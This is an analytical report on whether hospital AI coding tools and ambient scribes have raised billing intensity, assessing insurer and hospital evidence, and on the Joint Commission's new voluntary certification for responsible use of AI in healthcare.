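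This time the main example was major bowel surgery, where diagnoses of partial intestinal blockage rose by 55% and diagnoses of excess acid in the body by 33% between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025. Razia Hashmi, BCBSA's vice president of clinical affairs, said that patients with more complex diagnoses did not receive correspondingly more treatment. Anaemia diagnoses increased, for example, but transfusions did not.

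The $942 million should not be added to the March estimates, because the periods overlap and the analyses use different baselines. It is also modest, at roughly $4.70 per member per year, for companies that cover more than 100 million people. Niasse's headline attributes the costs to AI tools, which goes further than BCBSA's own evidence. Luke Chalker, BCBSA's senior vice president of product and data science, told CNBC that "multiple factors contribute to coding intensity" and that AI tools are "playing a role".

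Nearly 70% of health plans surveyed by the consultancy PwC ranked hospitals' and physicians' AI documentation and coding tools among the top three trends raising commercial costs in 2027 (Olsen, 2026, *Health plans say AI is pushing healthcare costs higher*). Labour and supplies still account for more of the increase (Kim, 2026, *AI was supposed to cut health care costs*). Mehmet Oz, the CMS administrator, who runs Medicare, expects AI to "turbocharge" billing in the short term but save money later (Hughes, 2026, *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says*).

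### How the analysts identified AI users

In the March study, Wennberg and colleagues grouped hospitals by how fast their coding rose, then observed that the rise coincided with the spread of AI. As support, they list press releases and case studies from companies that sell AI scribes and coding tools. They don't compare hospitals that use AI with hospitals that don't.

According to its web article, BCBSA also reviewed hospitals that had publicly disclosed using AI or whose vendors had done so. After one facility announced a switch to AI, a measure of its patients' complexity rose by 6.7%, compared with 0.9% at other facilities in the same state. BCBSA does not say how many facilities it checked before choosing this example.

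A public announcement is a poor measure of use because it can come months before the tool reaches most staff, or cover only one department. Some entries in the study's list are investments. Cedars-Sinai appears because it invested in the coding company Fathom, and Yale Medicine because it joined a funding round for CodaMetrix. The list also includes many ambient scribes, which clinicians use mostly in outpatient clinics, but the study examined hospital stays.

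Hospitals that did not announce AI use may be using it too. By 2025, 77% of US hospitals reported using generative AI, so a comparison group of such hospitals would contain many users. This overlap would tend to hide a real effect of AI, so it does not favour the insurers' conclusion.

More seriously, BCBSA also looked for hospitals whose billing resembled that of known AI adopters, and found that some had among the largest increases in complexity and payments. If the $663 million includes those hospitals, BCBSA has inferred AI use from rising bills and then attributed the rise to AI. Its web article does not make clear whether the total includes them. Neither Niasse nor Bot Mutiny explains how the September analysis identified AI users.

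### The insurers' argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Hospitals are coding more patients as complex.
2. Treatment has not increased to match.
3. The rise coincides with hospitals' adoption of AI.
4. Therefore AI has inflated hospitals' bills.

Hospitals accept that coding has risen but say patients are sicker. They also say they used to under-record illness, and they dispute the use of transfusions as a test of treatment. Even if all three claims are true, something other than AI could have caused the rise.

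### Whether patients are sicker

In its August 2026 fact sheet, the American Hospital Association (AHA) attributes the rise to an ageing population, more chronic disease and the movement of simpler cases to outpatient care, which leaves sicker patients in hospital beds. It cites a 5% rise between 2019 and 2024 in the case-mix index, which it calls a standard measure of how sick patients are. But the index can't show whether the higher codes are justified, because it is the average DRG weight of a hospital's patients and rises when hospitals record more secondary diagnoses, even if nobody is sicker.

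The other explanations fit some patients better than others. Simple operations have moved to outpatient clinics, which could make the remaining bowel surgery patients more complex. But this shift does little to explain the maternity figures, since almost all American mothers who give birth in a hospital are still inpatients. Ageing is also a weak explanation for anaemia tripling among new mothers in three years.

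Cheryl Ericson, the documentation specialist who wrote the RACmonitor article, cites a 2019 report that heavy bleeding after childbirth was becoming more common in developed countries, including the US. The Joint Commission responded to the danger with new safety measures, and Ericson suggests that staff may now recognise more cases. But a national trend should have affected most hospitals, and the anaemia code barely rose at those outside the high-growth group.

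Hashmi makes a similar point about the September results, asking in *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* (Muoio, 2026) why one of two similar hospitals treating similar patients would diverge from the other. It is a good question, but the cause could be a new documentation programme, a change of management or a consultant rather than AI.

The AHA replies that insurers also benefit from making patients look sick. Medicare pays private Medicare Advantage plans more for members with more recorded illness, and the AHA cites a MedPAC estimate that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to these plans in 2025. It also points out that some insurers that cut hospitals' payments for alleged upcoding tell investors that their own members are sicker. These complaints are relevant to insurers' credibility, but they don't show that hospitals' codes are right. They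 suggest that hospitals and insurers both tend to record more diagnoses when their payment depends on them.

### Whether anaemia without a transfusion is a real diagnosis

Wennberg and colleagues used transfusions because claims record them reliably, but many cases of anaemia after childbirth do not need a transfusion. Shawn Stack of the Healthcare Financial Management Association said clinicians often manage the condition with monitoring, iron, other medicines or observation. The coding guidelines behind the hip patient's appeal do not require a transfusion, so an insurer that demands one applies a stricter rule than coders must follow.

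Comparing anaemia diagnoses with transfusions is a limited test of whether hospitals inflate their bills. At the hospitals without rapid growth, which BCBSA does not accuse of inflating bills, the anaemia code was about seven times as common as transfusions throughout the study. At the high-growth hospitals, that ratio rose from five to about ten, and transfusions also rose by half, although from a very low level. These hospitals recorded about 20 additional anaemia diagnoses for each additional transfusion, which could mean that they began to record mild cases, false ones or both.

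Claims usually omit haemoglobin values, repeat blood counts and iron tablets, so reviewers have to read the chart to tell mild anaemia from a false diagnosis. One Blue Cross plan did this in the audit mentioned earlier and found that fewer than 20% of the anaemia cases at an outlier hospital system met clinical criteria.

The system recorded the anaemia in 2.9% of maternity admissions in 2022 and 23.5% in 2024. If the audited cases were typical, fewer than 5% of its maternity patients had a valid diagnosis in 2024, and most of the increase was upcoding. This is the best evidence in either analysis that some bills were inflated.

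However, the plan chose a system with an extreme record, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary hospitals. The plan's own obstetrician helped with the review, and the plan benefits when it finds invalid codes. The published account does not give the number of cases or explain the criteria in detail. An audit of a hospital with average growth would have shown how often the code is wrong in ordinary practice.

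Ericson agrees with part of the insurers' complaint, writing that some consulting companies have "pushed the boundaries" of what counts as blood loss anaemia and that some hospitals may over-report it. Ericson would query a physician only when the chart shows monitoring, evaluation or treatment beyond routine care, so a daily blood count that every surgical patient receives would not be enough. A coding tool that flags every low haemoglobin value would fail this standard unless someone had taught it what is routine at that hospital.

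### Whether hospitals used to miss these diagnoses

In *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs*, LaPointe (2026) reports that the toolmakers' main defence is that their products correct years of under-documentation and that the real problem is the billing system. Stack says hospitals have spent a decade improving their documentation and that AI helps them find conditions already in the record.

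The March study provides some support for this, though its conclusion does not mention it. The high-growth hospitals began with an anaemia rate of 4.0%, about half the 7.9% at other hospitals, so they may have been missing cases. If the other hospitals' rate is a fair benchmark, about half of the 8.3-point rise only closed that gap. Under-recording is a weaker explanation for the other half, which took the high-growth hospitals to a rate 50% higher than the rest.

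The figures for all complex admissions show the same pattern. The fastest-growing tenth of hospitals started below the others, passed them in the last quarter of 2023 and kept rising. Those hospitals could still defend the later increase by arguing that other hospitals continue to miss cases, but they would need chart reviews to show it.

Toolmakers mostly publish the revenue their products bring in, the figure hospitals want to see. In the case studies that Wennberg and colleagues collected, SmarterDx advertises $11.3 million a year at McLaren Health Care, and Arintra a 5.1% increase in revenue at Mercyhealth. Ambience reports a 4% increase in coding complexity at John Muir Health, which it attributes to more precise documentation. If accurate, these figures are more direct evidence that AI raises coding intensity than the timing of the insurers' claims data, but they do not show how many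 of the added codes were correct.

Cleveland Clinic's coders accepted only half of their AI tool's recommendations, which suggests that many AI-suggested codes would be wrong without careful review. Vanessa Moldovan of Magical, which sells automation for healthcare administration, told CNBC, "I think we're in danger of trusting it too much," and argued against fully autonomous coding because a false diagnosis can enter the patient's medical record.

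BCBSA's Hashmi told reporters that there may be "an element of correct coding" in the new codes, but that "technology-enabled upcoding" is more likely. This is Hashmi's judgement, and neither analysis measures what share of the new codes is correct.

### Whether AI caused the rise

AI explains the timing of the increase less well than BCBSA suggests. Wennberg and colleagues describe 2022 and 2023 as a baseline before hospitals had adopted much AI. Yet by the end of 2023, the share of complex admissions at the fastest-growing hospitals had already risen from 46.8% to 54.2%, more than half of the total increase. Some of these hospitals may have adopted AI early or used older coding software, but generative AI is unlikely to explain most of the rise through 2023.

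Coding intensity was also rising before generative AI existed. The study cites a federal investigation that found a trend towards more expensive Medicare stays between 2014 and 2019, and academic research that found a similar pattern between 2012 and 2016. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* cites an estimate that inpatient upcoding added $14.6 billion to hospital payments in 2019. That estimate covers more payers than BCBSA's figures, so the amounts are not directly comparable.

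BlueCross BlueShield of Tennessee's *Why AI in medical billing matters for health care costs* reports that the insurer's costs for a blood problem in new mothers rose by more than $2.6 million between 2021 and 2024, with little change in treatment. This evidence has a similar weakness, because part of that period came before most hospitals had generative tools.

The breadth of adoption also does not match the pattern in the claims. In a late 2024 survey cited by Wennberg and colleagues, 60% of 43 health systems were testing or using ambient scribes and 45% autonomous coding, but the steepest rise in complex coding was in 10% of hospitals. Differences between products and in how hospitals used them could explain the mismatch, since a scribe in a few clinics should have little effect on inpatient bills. In that case, those differences, rather than AI adoption itself, would separate the outliers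 from other hospitals.

AI probably contributed to the rise in coding. It makes it practical to search every chart for billable conditions, which hospitals already had a financial reason to do. Whaley says AI is "accelerating" those existing incentives. Marisa Greenwald of the consultancy Oliver Wyman told CNBC that it is "hard to disentangle" better accuracy from misuse and error, and Digital Health Insights calls the March research "not definitive". The two analyses and the audit support the claims that coding rose faster than one visible form of treatment and that at least one hospital system billed for many invalid diagnoses, but they don't establish how much of the $942 million is due to AI.

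The AHA told CNBC that the September analysis "lacks the context needed to meaningfully assess" the tools' effects on quality, access or spending. It added that AI helps hospitals record patients' conditions and plan their care, and repeated its complaint about insurers' automated denials and downcoding. Chalker answered that a qualified clinician always reviews "any clinical denial" by a Blue Cross company. That assurance may not cover downcoding, in which the insurer still pays part of the claim.

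### Scribes and higher-level visits

Reports that physicians bill for more complex visits after their health systems adopt AI scribes come largely from the Trilliant Health study. Medicare and other payers divide office visits into five levels by the difficulty of the medical decisions or the time spent, and pay more for the higher levels. Trilliant chose six large health systems that had announced that they used AI scribes, and measured the share of visits billed at levels 4 and 5.

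| | 2018 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New patients** | | | |
| System A | 51.3% | 64.8% | +13.5 points |
| System B | 42.9% | 57.6% | +14.7 points |
| System C | 60.5% | 80.0% | +19.5 points |
| System D | 44.5% | 63.7% | +19.2 points |
| System E | 47.5% | 67.0% | +19.5 points |
| System F | 43.7% | 60.2% | +16.5 points |
| **Established patients** | | | |
| System A | 59.8% | 67.2% | +7.4 points |
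| System B | 40.9% | 52.7% | +11.8 points |
| System C | 65.3% | 72.9% | +7.6 points |
| System D | 50.4% | 60.2% | +9.8 points |
| System E | 56.6% | 64.6% | +8.0 points |
| System F | 47.8% | 57.7% | +9.9 points |

Visit levels rose at systems that use scribes, but these figures don't establish that scribes caused the increase. Trilliant compared calendar years, not the months before and after each system introduced its tool. Allison Oakes, Trilliant's research chief, says in Healthcare Innovation's *What’s the Link Between Ambient Scribes and Increased Coding Intensity?* that the systems adopted scribes at different times. Trilliant also notes that adoption sped up only in the last two years, so much of the 2018–2024 period came before the tools were common.

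The study also has no comparison group, although earlier work by Trilliant offers a rough one. Across US physician offices, the share of visits billed at level 4 for established patients rose from 38.5% to 45.0% between 2018 and 2023. That 6.5-point increase covers only one code and a period one year shorter, but it is not far below the rise at systems with scribes.

The rules also changed mid-period. From January 2021, the level of a visit depended on medical decision-making or total time, with less emphasis on recording the patient's history and physical examination. The change also removed the lowest code for new patients. Trilliant's comparison of 2021 with 2024 avoids the initial effect but still shows higher levels in most areas of medicine. The largest rise was in a category that includes check-ups and screening, where the share of established patients' visits billed at high levels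 went from 46.6% to 62.9%. But physicians may have taken several years to adjust to the new rules.

Trilliant, whose main customers are hospitals and health systems, thinks fraud is unlikely because it would take a conspiracy between toolmakers or among physicians at unrelated health systems. This argument is weak because a vendor could tune a product to favour higher codes, and hundreds of physicians could accept its suggestions without any of them conspiring or intending to overcharge. Trilliant also describes scribes as following fixed rules, although the language models behind them can invent findings. Oakes acknowledges that there is no "hard evidence" on whether scribes improve accuracy or overstate complexity.

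A study at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), has a better design because it compares physicians who adopted a scribe with those who did not. Adopters gained 1.81 relative value units (RVUs) a week, worth $3,044 a year per physician, TechTarget reports. Medicare uses RVUs to set physicians' pay. Adopters also saw 0.80 more patients a week, an increase of 2.8%, and insurers did not deny a larger share of their claims, according to UCSF.

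An extra 0.80 visits a week is about 42 a year, so the additional income is about $73 per extra visit. More visits could therefore account for much of the gain, and higher billing levels for the rest. The lead author, A Jay Holmgren, says it is unclear from the study how much comes from additional services and how much from changes in coding. The adopters were volunteers at one health system. The denial rate held steady, but insurers can pay claims that are coded incorrectly.

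Advisory Board (2026) describes how an AI scribe could raise a visit's billing level without any false statement. A physician short of time may manage three problems, write down only one and bill at level 3. With a complete note, the same visit may qualify for level 4. Caroline Pearson, who directs the Peterson Health Technology Institute, says that investors, insurers and hospitals agree in private that it is "quite clear scribes are increasing coding intensity". They do not agree on whether the higher levels are correct.

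Higher billing codes raise spending even when they are correct. Oakes gives the example of a visit that once cost $100 and now costs $130 for the same treatment. If physicians were undercharging before, the old price was too low under the payer's own rules, but patients and employers would still pay more. Insurers could reasonably ask to renegotiate the price of each billing level.

### A study that could separate better recording from inflation

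Suppose a hospital has 1,000 deliveries a year, and claims with the anaemia code rise from 40 to 123 a year after it installs an AI coding tool. Independent reviewers read all the charts and find that 100 mothers had anaemia in both the year before and the year after. The 123 claims could include all 100 mothers with anaemia and 23 without it, or they could miss many of the 100 and include more mothers without it.

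| Per 1,000 deliveries | Before the tool | After, if mostly better recording | After, if mostly inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims with the anaemia code | 40 | 123 | 123 |
| Code correct | 36 | 95 | 45 |
| Code unsupported | 4 | 28 | 78 |
| Anaemia present but not coded | 64 | 5 | 55 |

Of the 83 additional codes, 59 are correct if the tool mostly improves recording, and nine are correct if it mostly inflates bills. An insurer that counts codes would see the same rise in both cases. An audit limited to claims with the code would find the unsupported diagnoses but not the missed ones, and a vendor that looks only for missed diagnoses would not find the unsupported ones. Reviewers therefore need a random sample of all deliveries, with and without the code.

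To find out whether AI caused the change, a health system could switch the tool on at its hospitals in random order and use those still waiting as controls, as the Wisconsin trial did with clinicians and their scribes. If random order is impractical, researchers could use software logs instead of press releases to date when staff began using the tool, and check that hospitals with and without it had similar coding trends before then.

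Hospitals and insurers would have to agree on the clinical criteria before anyone saw the results. For anaemia, these might include how far haemoglobin fell, symptoms, and treatment or monitoring beyond routine care. Reviewers should not know whether the hospital was using the tool or what it had billed. Researchers could use the tool's logs of which codes it suggested and which ones staff accepted to distinguish its effect from that of a new documentation programme.

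The trial should also measure length of stay, nursing time and medicines. If newly coded patients had anaemia but needed no more care than patients without it, the codes would be accurate but the payment would be too high. The remedy would then be to change the DRG weight or the definition of a CC, since the hospital would have followed the rules.

A similar test would work for office visits. Coders could listen to recordings from before and after a clinic introduced a scribe, assign each visit a billing level without seeing the note or the bill, and compare it with the level billed. The clinic would have to record some visits before it introduced the scribe, with patients' consent, and keep the recordings until the coders had reviewed them.

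One large health system could run either trial, because it has the charts, the bills and the software logs. Insurers would probably accept the result only if they helped set the criteria and choose the reviewers.

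## What the Joint Commission certifies

Since 1 June 2026, hospitals have been able to apply for the Joint Commission's voluntary Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH) certification, which gives them outside confirmation that they manage their AI responsibly. So far, only Hackensack Meridian Health in New Jersey seems to have said that it is certified. It runs 18 hospitals, about 0.3% of the country's 6,100.

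The certificate covers how an organisation governs AI. It does not approve products or affect accreditation. Reviewers also do not judge whether a particular use of AI is appropriate, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026). A hospital could therefore hold the certificate while using a mediocre AI scribe, if it chose and monitored the scribe as the standards require.

### Who can apply

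Fierce Healthcare reports that any healthcare organisation may apply, but the launch announcement in 24x7, *Joint Commission Releases Voluntary Responsible Use AI Healthcare Certification*, describes a narrower programme for "hospitals, critical access hospitals, and health systems".

The narrower version is more likely to be the formal rule. The Joint Commission accredits hospitals and critical access hospitals under separate programmes, so an announcement that names both seems to be listing the eligible types. Applicants do not need Joint Commission accreditation, as the health lawyer Tonoc Bonilla (2026) confirms, and Fierce Healthcare may have confused this with the question of which types are eligible. In September 2025 the Joint Commission had instead planned to offer the certification to the more than 22,000 organisations it already accredited or certified, HIT Consultant reported.

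A clinic that belongs to a health system would presumably be covered by the system's application. An independent clinic should check with the Joint Commission before preparing its own.

### From seven elements to five areas

Before writing the September 2025 guidance with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), the Joint Commission met industry groups, surveyed hospitals it accredits and reviewed existing frameworks, including one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, has seven elements, while the certification has five areas. The Joint Commission does not seem to have published a comparison of the two, so the table matches the elements to the areas by subject.

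| Element of the 2025 guidance | Main recommendation | Certification area |
|---|---|---|
| AI policies and governance structures | Write policies, name someone to lead and keep the board informed | Governance |
| Patient privacy and transparency | Protect patients' data and tell them when AI directly affects their care | Privacy: data management. Transparency: transparency, education and training |
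| Data security and data use protections | Encrypt data, restrict access and limit what vendors may do with it | Data management |
| Ongoing quality monitoring | Ask vendors how they tested a tool, then keep checking it locally | Monitoring and validation |
| Voluntary, blinded reporting of safety events | Share incidents with an independent body without identifying the hospital | None by name; the closest is monitoring and validation |
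| Risk and bias assessment | Record each tool's risks and check it on the patients it will serve | Risk and bias reduction |
| Education and training | Train staff for their role and the tools they use | Transparency, education and training |

Most of the guidance carried over into the certification. The Joint Commission combined privacy with data security, and transparency with staff training. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026) lists six areas instead of five only because it counts patient transparency and staff training separately.

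Blinded reporting is the only element without an obvious successor. Under the guidance, a hospital would record an AI error, such as an unsafe recommendation or a tool getting much worse after an update, internally like any other patient-safety event. It would then send the details, without names, to an outside body that looks for patterns across hospitals. If an AI scribe began omitting the word "no" from notes after a software update, one hospital might see two cases and dismiss them, but a body collecting reports from 50 hospitals would see the pattern.

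No public account of the certification mentions a requirement to report incidents to an outside body. Tonoc Bonilla does not list it among the subjects of the standards, and neither Joint Commission executive who described the programme to Healthcare Dive brought it up. It may remain as a detail of the monitoring standards. But the Joint Commission and CHAI wanted reporting to be voluntary so that it would not add to regulation, and requiring it for certification would fit poorly with that aim. A hospital can probably earn the certificate without reporting any incidents externally.

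Hospitals that want to report AI errors can send them to ECRI, a patient safety nonprofit. ECRI opened its reporting network to these errors in August 2026, according to Taylor (2026) in *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*.

### What a hospital has to show

The Joint Commission does not appear to have made the full standards freely available, and public accounts omit the price and how long a certificate lasts. This section combines the requirements described by lawyers, journalists and Joint Commission staff with the more detailed advice in the 2025 guidance. The guidance gives a good idea of what a reviewer will look for, but some of its recommendations may not have become requirements.

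**Governance.** A hospital needs a written AI policy for the whole organisation. According to Tonoc Bonilla, the policy must define which tools it covers, set out permitted and prohibited uses, and fit with the hospital's other policies. The hospital also needs a governance structure, but each organisation decides what it looks like, Ken Grubbs, who runs the Joint Commission's accreditation and certification operations, told Healthcare Dive. The guidance suggests a named person with technical expertise, supported by people from areas such as compliance, cybersecurity and clinical care, who do not have to form a new committee. A reviewer would expect to see the policy and some record of how the structure has been used, such as in a decision to buy a particular tool.

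**Data management.** The hospital must have processes to protect patient data from theft and unauthorised access. The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend that vendor contracts state what the vendor may do with the data, limit sharing to what the task needs, forbid attempts to re-identify patients and let the hospital audit the vendor. For an ambient scribe, the contract would state whether the vendor may keep recordings of visits and use them to train its next model. The reviewer at Hackensack Meridian asked for a vendor contract.

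**Risk and bias reduction.** The hospital needs a plan to find and reduce risks and biases in its AI tools, according to Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026). The guidance gives the example of a tool developed mainly on younger, healthier patients, which may perform worse on older ones. A hospital that bought such a tool should ask the vendor which patients it was tested on, then check the results among the hospital's own patients. CHAI's standard form for the vendor's answers, called a model card, describes the tool's intended use and possible risks. The evidence would be the hospital's risk rating for the tool and the supporting data. The guidance repeatedly qualifies this advice with "when possible", since a small hospital may have too few patients in some groups to detect a difference.

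**Monitoring and validation.** Grubbs says organisations need some kind of registry of the AI products they use, and must track changes to those products and monitor them as they would any other quality or safety programme. The guidance recommends testing tools regularly, comparing their outputs with known results, and having a way to report repeated errors to hospital leaders and the vendor. It recommends more frequent checks for tools closer to clinical decisions, and advises hospitals to settle in the contract who does the monitoring. None of the public accounts mentions a minimum accuracy for the tools.

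**Transparency, education and training.** Staff must receive training on the AI tools their organisation uses. William Walders, the Joint Commission's chief digital and information officer, says the training should be specific to their role and to the use of the tool. A nurse who reads sepsis alerts would therefore need different training from a coder who accepts suggested diagnoses. Digital Health Insights reports that the assessment also covers support for patient transparency and consent. The guidance gives hospitals a lot of discretion because it says they should notify patients "when appropriate" and obtain consent where relevant. Hackensack Meridian Health tells patients they can ask their care team how AI may support their care, which leaves it to patients to raise the subject.

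Many hospitals may find their largest gap in training. Healthcare Dive's *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification* (2026) cites a Wolters Kluwer report in which only 27% of clinicians say they know how their organisation is handling AI governance. A hospital can easily show a reviewer a written policy, but talking to a clinician who has never heard of it can make the reviewer doubt that it is followed.

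### How the review works

Joel Klein, Hackensack Meridian's chief digital and information officer, says in Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026) that the Joint Commission reviewed the health system using a tracer, the same method it uses in hospital surveys. A tracer normally follows one patient's care through the hospital and checks each step. In this review, the reviewer picked an AI tool from the health system's inventory and asked to see everything connected with it.

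The review covered the contract, the data Hackensack Meridian had used to evaluate the tool, its process for introducing the tool and its risk assessment. The reviewer chose a long, heavily negotiated contract with one of the system's largest corporate partners. The reviewer then interviewed people who used the tool, or were supposed to, to learn whether they followed its output without question and whether it helped or got in the way. Some might not have known it existed. An emergency nurse told the reviewer that she or her colleagues treat the output as one more data point, like a white blood cell count.

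The interviews are the most valuable part of this method because they can reveal that staff ignore the policy or trust the tool too much. However, Klein is describing a review that his own organisation passed, and it is the only review with a public account. The process took three weeks, according to Healthcare Dive.

The Joint Commission has a related certification for the responsible use of health data, meaning the reuse of patients' records for purposes beyond their own care, such as developing algorithms. The practical details below come from that programme's *Responsible Use of Health Data Certification Review Process Guide* (2025) and apply to the AI certification only by analogy.

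For the health-data programme, one reviewer conducts a one-day review by video. First-time applicants get 30 days' notice, and organisations renewing their certificates get seven business days. The hospital presents its approach for half an hour. It must provide an organisation chart and policies on six subjects, including data use agreements and algorithm validation. The reviewer also examines minutes showing that patients' representatives have discussed data use, and checks at least three staff files for evidence of training. The day ends with a preliminary report that lists any required improvements, which the Joint Commission's central office can still change.

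A health system can apply for this certificate as a single corporate body. If its hospitals run their own data projects, the reviewer looks at a sample of them. If the AI programme works the same way, a certificate for 18 hospitals could be based on evidence from a few. Advance notice would also make the review easier to prepare for than an accreditation survey, which is unannounced.

The analogy is limited because the health-data review mostly involves managers and staff who handle data, while the reviewer at Hackensack Meridian spoke to nurses about a tool they used with patients. Interviews like those with the nurses could take more than a day in a large health system.

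### How CHAI's playbooks fit in

CHAI published its governance playbooks on 27 May 2026, five days before the Joint Commission launched the certification. The playbooks turn the 2025 guidance into steps hospitals can follow, with examples and baseline controls. CHAI (2026) says more than 150 health AI leaders took part in the workshops and working groups that produced them.

Most of the eight playbooks have a clear counterpart in the certification. Those on AI policy and organisational structure help with governance. According to Healthcare Dive, the one on structure covers how to set up a committee and a method for assessing tools. Others cover data management, risk and impact assessments, and education and training. The playbook on lifecycle management, which follows a tool from selection to retirement, seems closest to the monitoring area. Managing outside suppliers and the staff and money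 that governance needs do not appear in the names of the certification's five areas. Suppliers matter in practice, since the reviewer at Hackensack Meridian started with a contract.

It is less clear how closely the certification follows the playbooks. The original plan was to finish the playbooks and then base the certification on them, and Healthcare Dive reports that the Joint Commission did use them. The two releases came less than a week apart, so the Joint Commission must have worked from drafts. CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, describes the playbooks and the certification only as "tightly aligned". A hospital that follows the playbooks should be well prepared for certification, but they are not the standards that reviewers apply, and a hospital can use them without seeking certification.

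The playbooks are also free. *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026), a CHAI presentation for health centres in New York, describes CHAI's materials as suitable for organisations of any size, including small community clinics. For a hospital with little money, the playbooks may offer much of the practical benefit of certification without the fee, but they cannot provide an outside check on whether the hospital does what its documents describe.

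### URAC and the American College of Radiology

The Joint Commission promoted its programme as the "first of its kind", and Garewal repeats the claim. Two other organisations also describe their programmes as firsts.

In April 2025, URAC, which accredits pharmacies, health plans and other healthcare businesses, announced that its Health Care AI Accreditation was on track for the third quarter of that year, according to *The Joint Commission, CHAI Partner on AI Best Practices, Certification* (Healthcare Innovation, 2025). *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations* (Pennic, 2026) reported on 5 August 2026 that the first awards went to Guidehealth, RediMinds and SandsRx. None of the three is a hospital. *Under the Microscope* (Gaikwad, 2026), an applicant's account of the review, calls URAC's program the first AI accreditation in healthcare.

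URAC announced its programme well before the Joint Commission launched one, but Hackensack Meridian announced its certificate a week before URAC's first awards. Both claims to be first are defensible because the programmes have different names and, so far, different customers. URAC's use of the word "accreditation" may mislead hospitals, since its AI programme does not replace the accreditation that satisfies Medicare's conditions.

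The American College of Radiology, a professional body that also accredits imaging facilities, plans to pilot its programme at ten sites in 2027. A programme for one specialty could test AI more directly than a hospital-wide review can. When an AI tool marks a possible fracture on a scan, its finding can be compared with the radiologist's final report, and a department produces thousands of such pairs. A visit note drafted by AI has no equivalent check unless someone listens to the recording. The college has yet to try out the standards that will determine whether this comparison is required.

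A hospital could eventually hold the Joint Commission's certificate for the whole organisation and the college's for its imaging department. An organisation that passes one of the three has not necessarily met the standards of another, so they are not levels of the same qualification.

### Whether certification makes AI use safer

Jonathan Perlin, the Joint Commission's president, says the certification gives healthcare organisations a "blueprint for safely and appropriately using AI". It would make patients safer only if hospitals changed their practices to pass and those changes prevented errors. Reviewers would also have to distinguish hospitals that follow good practices from those that only document them, and the hospitals with the weakest controls would have to apply.

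Certification probably changed little at Hackensack Meridian, which had already used its governance framework for four years and passed in three weeks. It could change much more at a hospital that has to list its AI tools for the first time before applying. Anderson told Healthcare Dive that many of CHAI's member health systems are preparing to seek certification. Any improvement in safety would come from that preparation, so a study that compared hospitals only before and after the certification date would miss it.

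Hospitals also have reasons to apply that are unrelated to safety. The law firm Baker Donelson's *AI Governance in Health Care* suggests that a certificate could serve as evidence of responsible practice in litigation or before a regulator. Certification is also good publicity. When the Virginia system Inova became the first to earn the health-data certification, it held an event with a US senator and a member of Congress, according to the Joint Commission's *Inova First in Nation to Achieve Responsible Use of Health Data Certification* (2024). These motives are harmless if the standards are demanding, but they give hospitals a reason to do only the minimum needed to pass.

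The certification cannot explain why so few health systems have deployed generative AI widely, although Garewal lists it as one of four constraints responsible. Deloitte collected its figures in August and September 2025, about nine months before the programme began. The certification is also voluntary, so a hospital that finds it burdensome can choose not to apply.

Better processes could plausibly reduce errors, but this is untested. Some requirements address known ways for AI to fail. A hospital that tracks software updates, for example, can retest a scribe when the vendor replaces the underlying model. Other requirements are less certain to help, since no policy can stop a tired surgeon from signing a draft without reading it. Garewal cites a survey of 2,240 nurses by the recruitment company Incredible Health. Among nurses whose employers had given them thoughtful AI training, 24% saved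 more than an hour a day, compared with 16% of those without training. The difference is modest, and the figures measure time saved, not safety. Employers that train their staff well may also buy better tools, which could explain some of the difference.

The Joint Commission checks processes rather than results, and critics can fairly object to that, but it would have struggled to set a standard for results in 2026. To cap the share of visit notes with a serious error, it would need an agreed definition of a serious error and a practical way to count them, and even the two large randomised trials of scribes did not produce a serious-error rate. Walders says the Joint Commission wrote the standards to remain useful as AI changes rapidly, and a fixed accuracy threshold would soon be out of date. The Joint Commission could still require each hospital to measure the error rate of its own riskiest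 tools and show the reviewer how it responded. The monitoring requirement may already amount to this, but the public descriptions are too general to tell.

The tracer method is good at finding a gap between policy and practice for the tool that the reviewer selects. How much it reveals about the other tools depends on how many the reviewer traces, which the Joint Commission has not said publicly. Suppose a health system has 100 AI tools and manages ten of them badly. A reviewer who picks three at random has only a 27% chance of picking at least one of the ten:

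1 − (90/100 × 89/99 × 88/98) ≈ 0.27

With ten tools, the chance would be about 67%. A sensible reviewer would start with the tools that could do the most harm rather than choose at random. But a reviewer who chooses from the inventory can't select a tool the hospital doesn't know about, such as the chatbots clinicians use on their phones or the programs staff build themselves. Interviews with staff might reveal these if the reviewer asks about them.

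The hospital also decides which tools its policy covers. Hospitals have asked Walders whether the AI in a laundry's washing machines needs to go through governance. He would say no, because a washing machine makes no clinical decisions, but he leaves the answer to the hospital. This discretion matters more for billing. The 2025 guidance includes coding, prior authorisation and revenue cycle tools, but Walders told Healthcare Dive that the Joint Commission focuses on AI that affects safety and quality. A hospital might reasonably conclude that its coding assistant falls outside the certificate, which would then not assure an insurer that the hospital's AI-suggested diagnoses are sound.

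### Small hospitals and the fee

The first certificate went to one of New Jersey's largest health systems, which has a team dedicated to evaluating AI. If other well-resourced systems follow, the programme will mostly certify hospitals that already had good controls. Any later comparison with uncertified hospitals would then overstate the programme's effect, because certified hospitals would probably have had fewer AI errors anyway. Small and rural hospitals, many of which now use AI scribes, might benefit more from an outside check but have fewer people to prepare for one.

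Grubbs says the Joint Commission set principles, let each organisation choose how to meet them, and asked hospitals during a field review how much work the certification would take. It then changed the draft. For example, Walders says it had considered prescribing who should sit on a hospital's AI governance body, but dropped the idea because staff in some small hospitals fill several roles, with the chief operating officer also fixing the boiler. He says a clinic in Oklahoma that needs an ultrasound machine with built-in AI should be able to assess it without finding "seven different titles with seven unique expertises".

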